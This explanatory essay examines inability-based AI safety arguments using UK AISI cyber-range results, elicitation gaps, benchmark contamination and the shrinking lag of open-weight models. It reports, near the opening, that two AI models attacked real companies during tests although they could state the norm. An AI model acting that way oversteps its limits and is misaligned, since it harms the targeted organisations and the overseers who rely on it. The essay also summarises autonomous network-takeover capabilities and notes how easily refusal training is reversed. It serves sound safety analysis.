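A year later, Barnett restated his point in terms of behaviour. He wrote that around 2015 many people expected an AI to follow its stated goal rigidly and to an extreme, whereas language models usually do what the user meant. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were not being too literal either when they attacked real companies during tests. Both models could state the norm but did not follow it.

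Progress in language has therefore weakened the worry that a powerful machine would be too literal-minded to know what people wanted. The worry that a machine might know what people want but do something else remains, because it never depended on machines failing to understand.

### The form of an inability argument

A capability gap can also be reassuring, and closing it removes that reassurance. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four ways a developer can argue that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe. The system may be unable to cause one, or outside controls may prevent it. The system may be trustworthy enough not to cause one even though it could. If systems become too advanced for people to assess, credible AI advisers may judge them safe. Inability is the simplest of these arguments because it requires no claims about the system's goals or how well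 anyone monitors it.

An inability argument usually has four premises:

1. A system would need a certain ability to cause the harm.
2. Testers looked for that ability and did not find it.
3. If the system had the ability, the tests would probably have revealed it.
4. Nothing that happens after the tests will give the system the ability.

The conclusion is that the system can't cause the harm. The third premise fails if the testers didn't try hard enough. The fourth fails if somebody trains the model further, gives it better tools, or lets it work longer. A new model doesn't refute the argument about an old one, but the developer has to test the new model and make the argument again.

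### Eight months of simulated attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured one such ability with a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps over ten attempts and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, which it did in three of ten attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

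Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February, so a general assurance that AI models couldn't complete such an attack would have held for about two months. Even for Opus 4.6, counting only completed attacks, ten failures could not rule out a success rate of one in four. A model that succeeds 26% of the time would still fail all ten attempts in about 5% of such tests (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

The average number of steps completed gives little warning either. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that succeeded at each step 96.3% of the time would finish 30% of its attempts. Raising that rate to 98.4% would double the share of finished attempts to 60%. Real steps differ in difficulty, so a model may also be stuck at one step for months and then complete both that step and all the later ones.

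A second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", includes industrial equipment. The April version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure was only weak evidence that it couldn't attack industrial systems. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

These two versions had the same product name, so anyone making an inability argument has to specify which version it covers. Confusion over versions also affected the public debate. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* that some people saw little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 partly because Mythos Preview existed in an early form and a much stronger April form. Epoch AI puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend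 in cyber ability since early 2025.

Forecasts of how long a safety margin would last have also quickly become outdated. AISI estimates how long a hacking task, measured in expert working time, models can complete with an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. If a dangerous operation required tasks eight times as long as a model can manage, the model would need three doublings to reach it, which would take 24 months at the earlier rate and about 14 at the later one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI could not tell whether they were part of a new trend.

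After the April results, developers could still have argued that models couldn't attack a well-defended network. The Last Ones had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI said it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a defended network. AISI then spent five months building a harder network, "Zero Energy", with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

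In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, typically in about 15 hours and for $168. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times out of 11, at a typical cost of $429.

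In this test, a setup error gave the models more initial access to the network than AISI had intended, though it gave them no login credentials. AISI also tested them without the safeguards that public versions have. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. An argument that AI is safe only because it can't carry out such attacks now has to depend on what alert human defenders could do to stop it, which these tests didn't measure.

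### How much of a gap is in the test

Testers can also make a model look less capable than it is. When AISI estimates how long a task models can complete, it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and runs the models with simple software. It sets the limit because the newest models otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a maximum length. Under the limit, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks but not on the sixth. When AISI removed the limit, the same model solved the sixth task on every attempt. In the simulated networks, where models could use up to 100 million tokens, Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at the limit.

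A striking recent example of elicitation comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, uses to compare models. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own context management features, which control what information stays available to the model during a long task.

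The higher score shows that the standard test understated what the model could do. It would have been wrong to conclude from the 62.7% that the model could not solve the remaining challenges, and the third premise of a safety argument based on that conclusion would have been false.

The 62.7% score is still valid, because comparisons between models are fairer when they all use the same software, and ARC Prize treats the standard figure as the one to compare. A company deciding whether to rely on the model should look at results with the software it will run. The higher score measures the model and OpenAI's software together, and the difference between the scores doesn't show which feature was responsible or whether it would help as much on other tasks.

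Better software doesn't close every gap either. In experiments on faulty production systems by Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra did better when it could see its whole conversation. But the gain was too small for missing context to explain why every model nearly always failed when a fault had two independent causes.

A score can also be too high. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis of OpenAI's published figures, reports that the model scored 100% on a hacking benchmark called ExploitBench but only 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The model may have remembered some of the older vulnerabilities from its training. When a tester wants to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, an inflated score leads to some unnecessary caution, while a score that is too low could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

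### When inability no longer holds

A developer whose model has gained a dangerous ability needs one of the other arguments that Clymer and colleagues describe, usually that safeguards will prevent harm. Developers who keep a model on their own computers can monitor its use, block some requests, ban users and withdraw it. They can't do this with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. The training that makes such a model refuse harmful requests is often easy to reverse, so by far the strongest argument for releasing it is that it lacks dangerous abilities.

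AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On The Last Ones, the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.2, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 had. AISI warned that these results did not show whether open-weight models would match the later jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

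The lag gives defenders some time to find and fix weaknesses with the best closed models before attackers can run similar models without safeguards. If a developer releases a model's weights because tests failed to bring out an ability the model already had, nobody can recall the copies after someone finds a better way to use the model.
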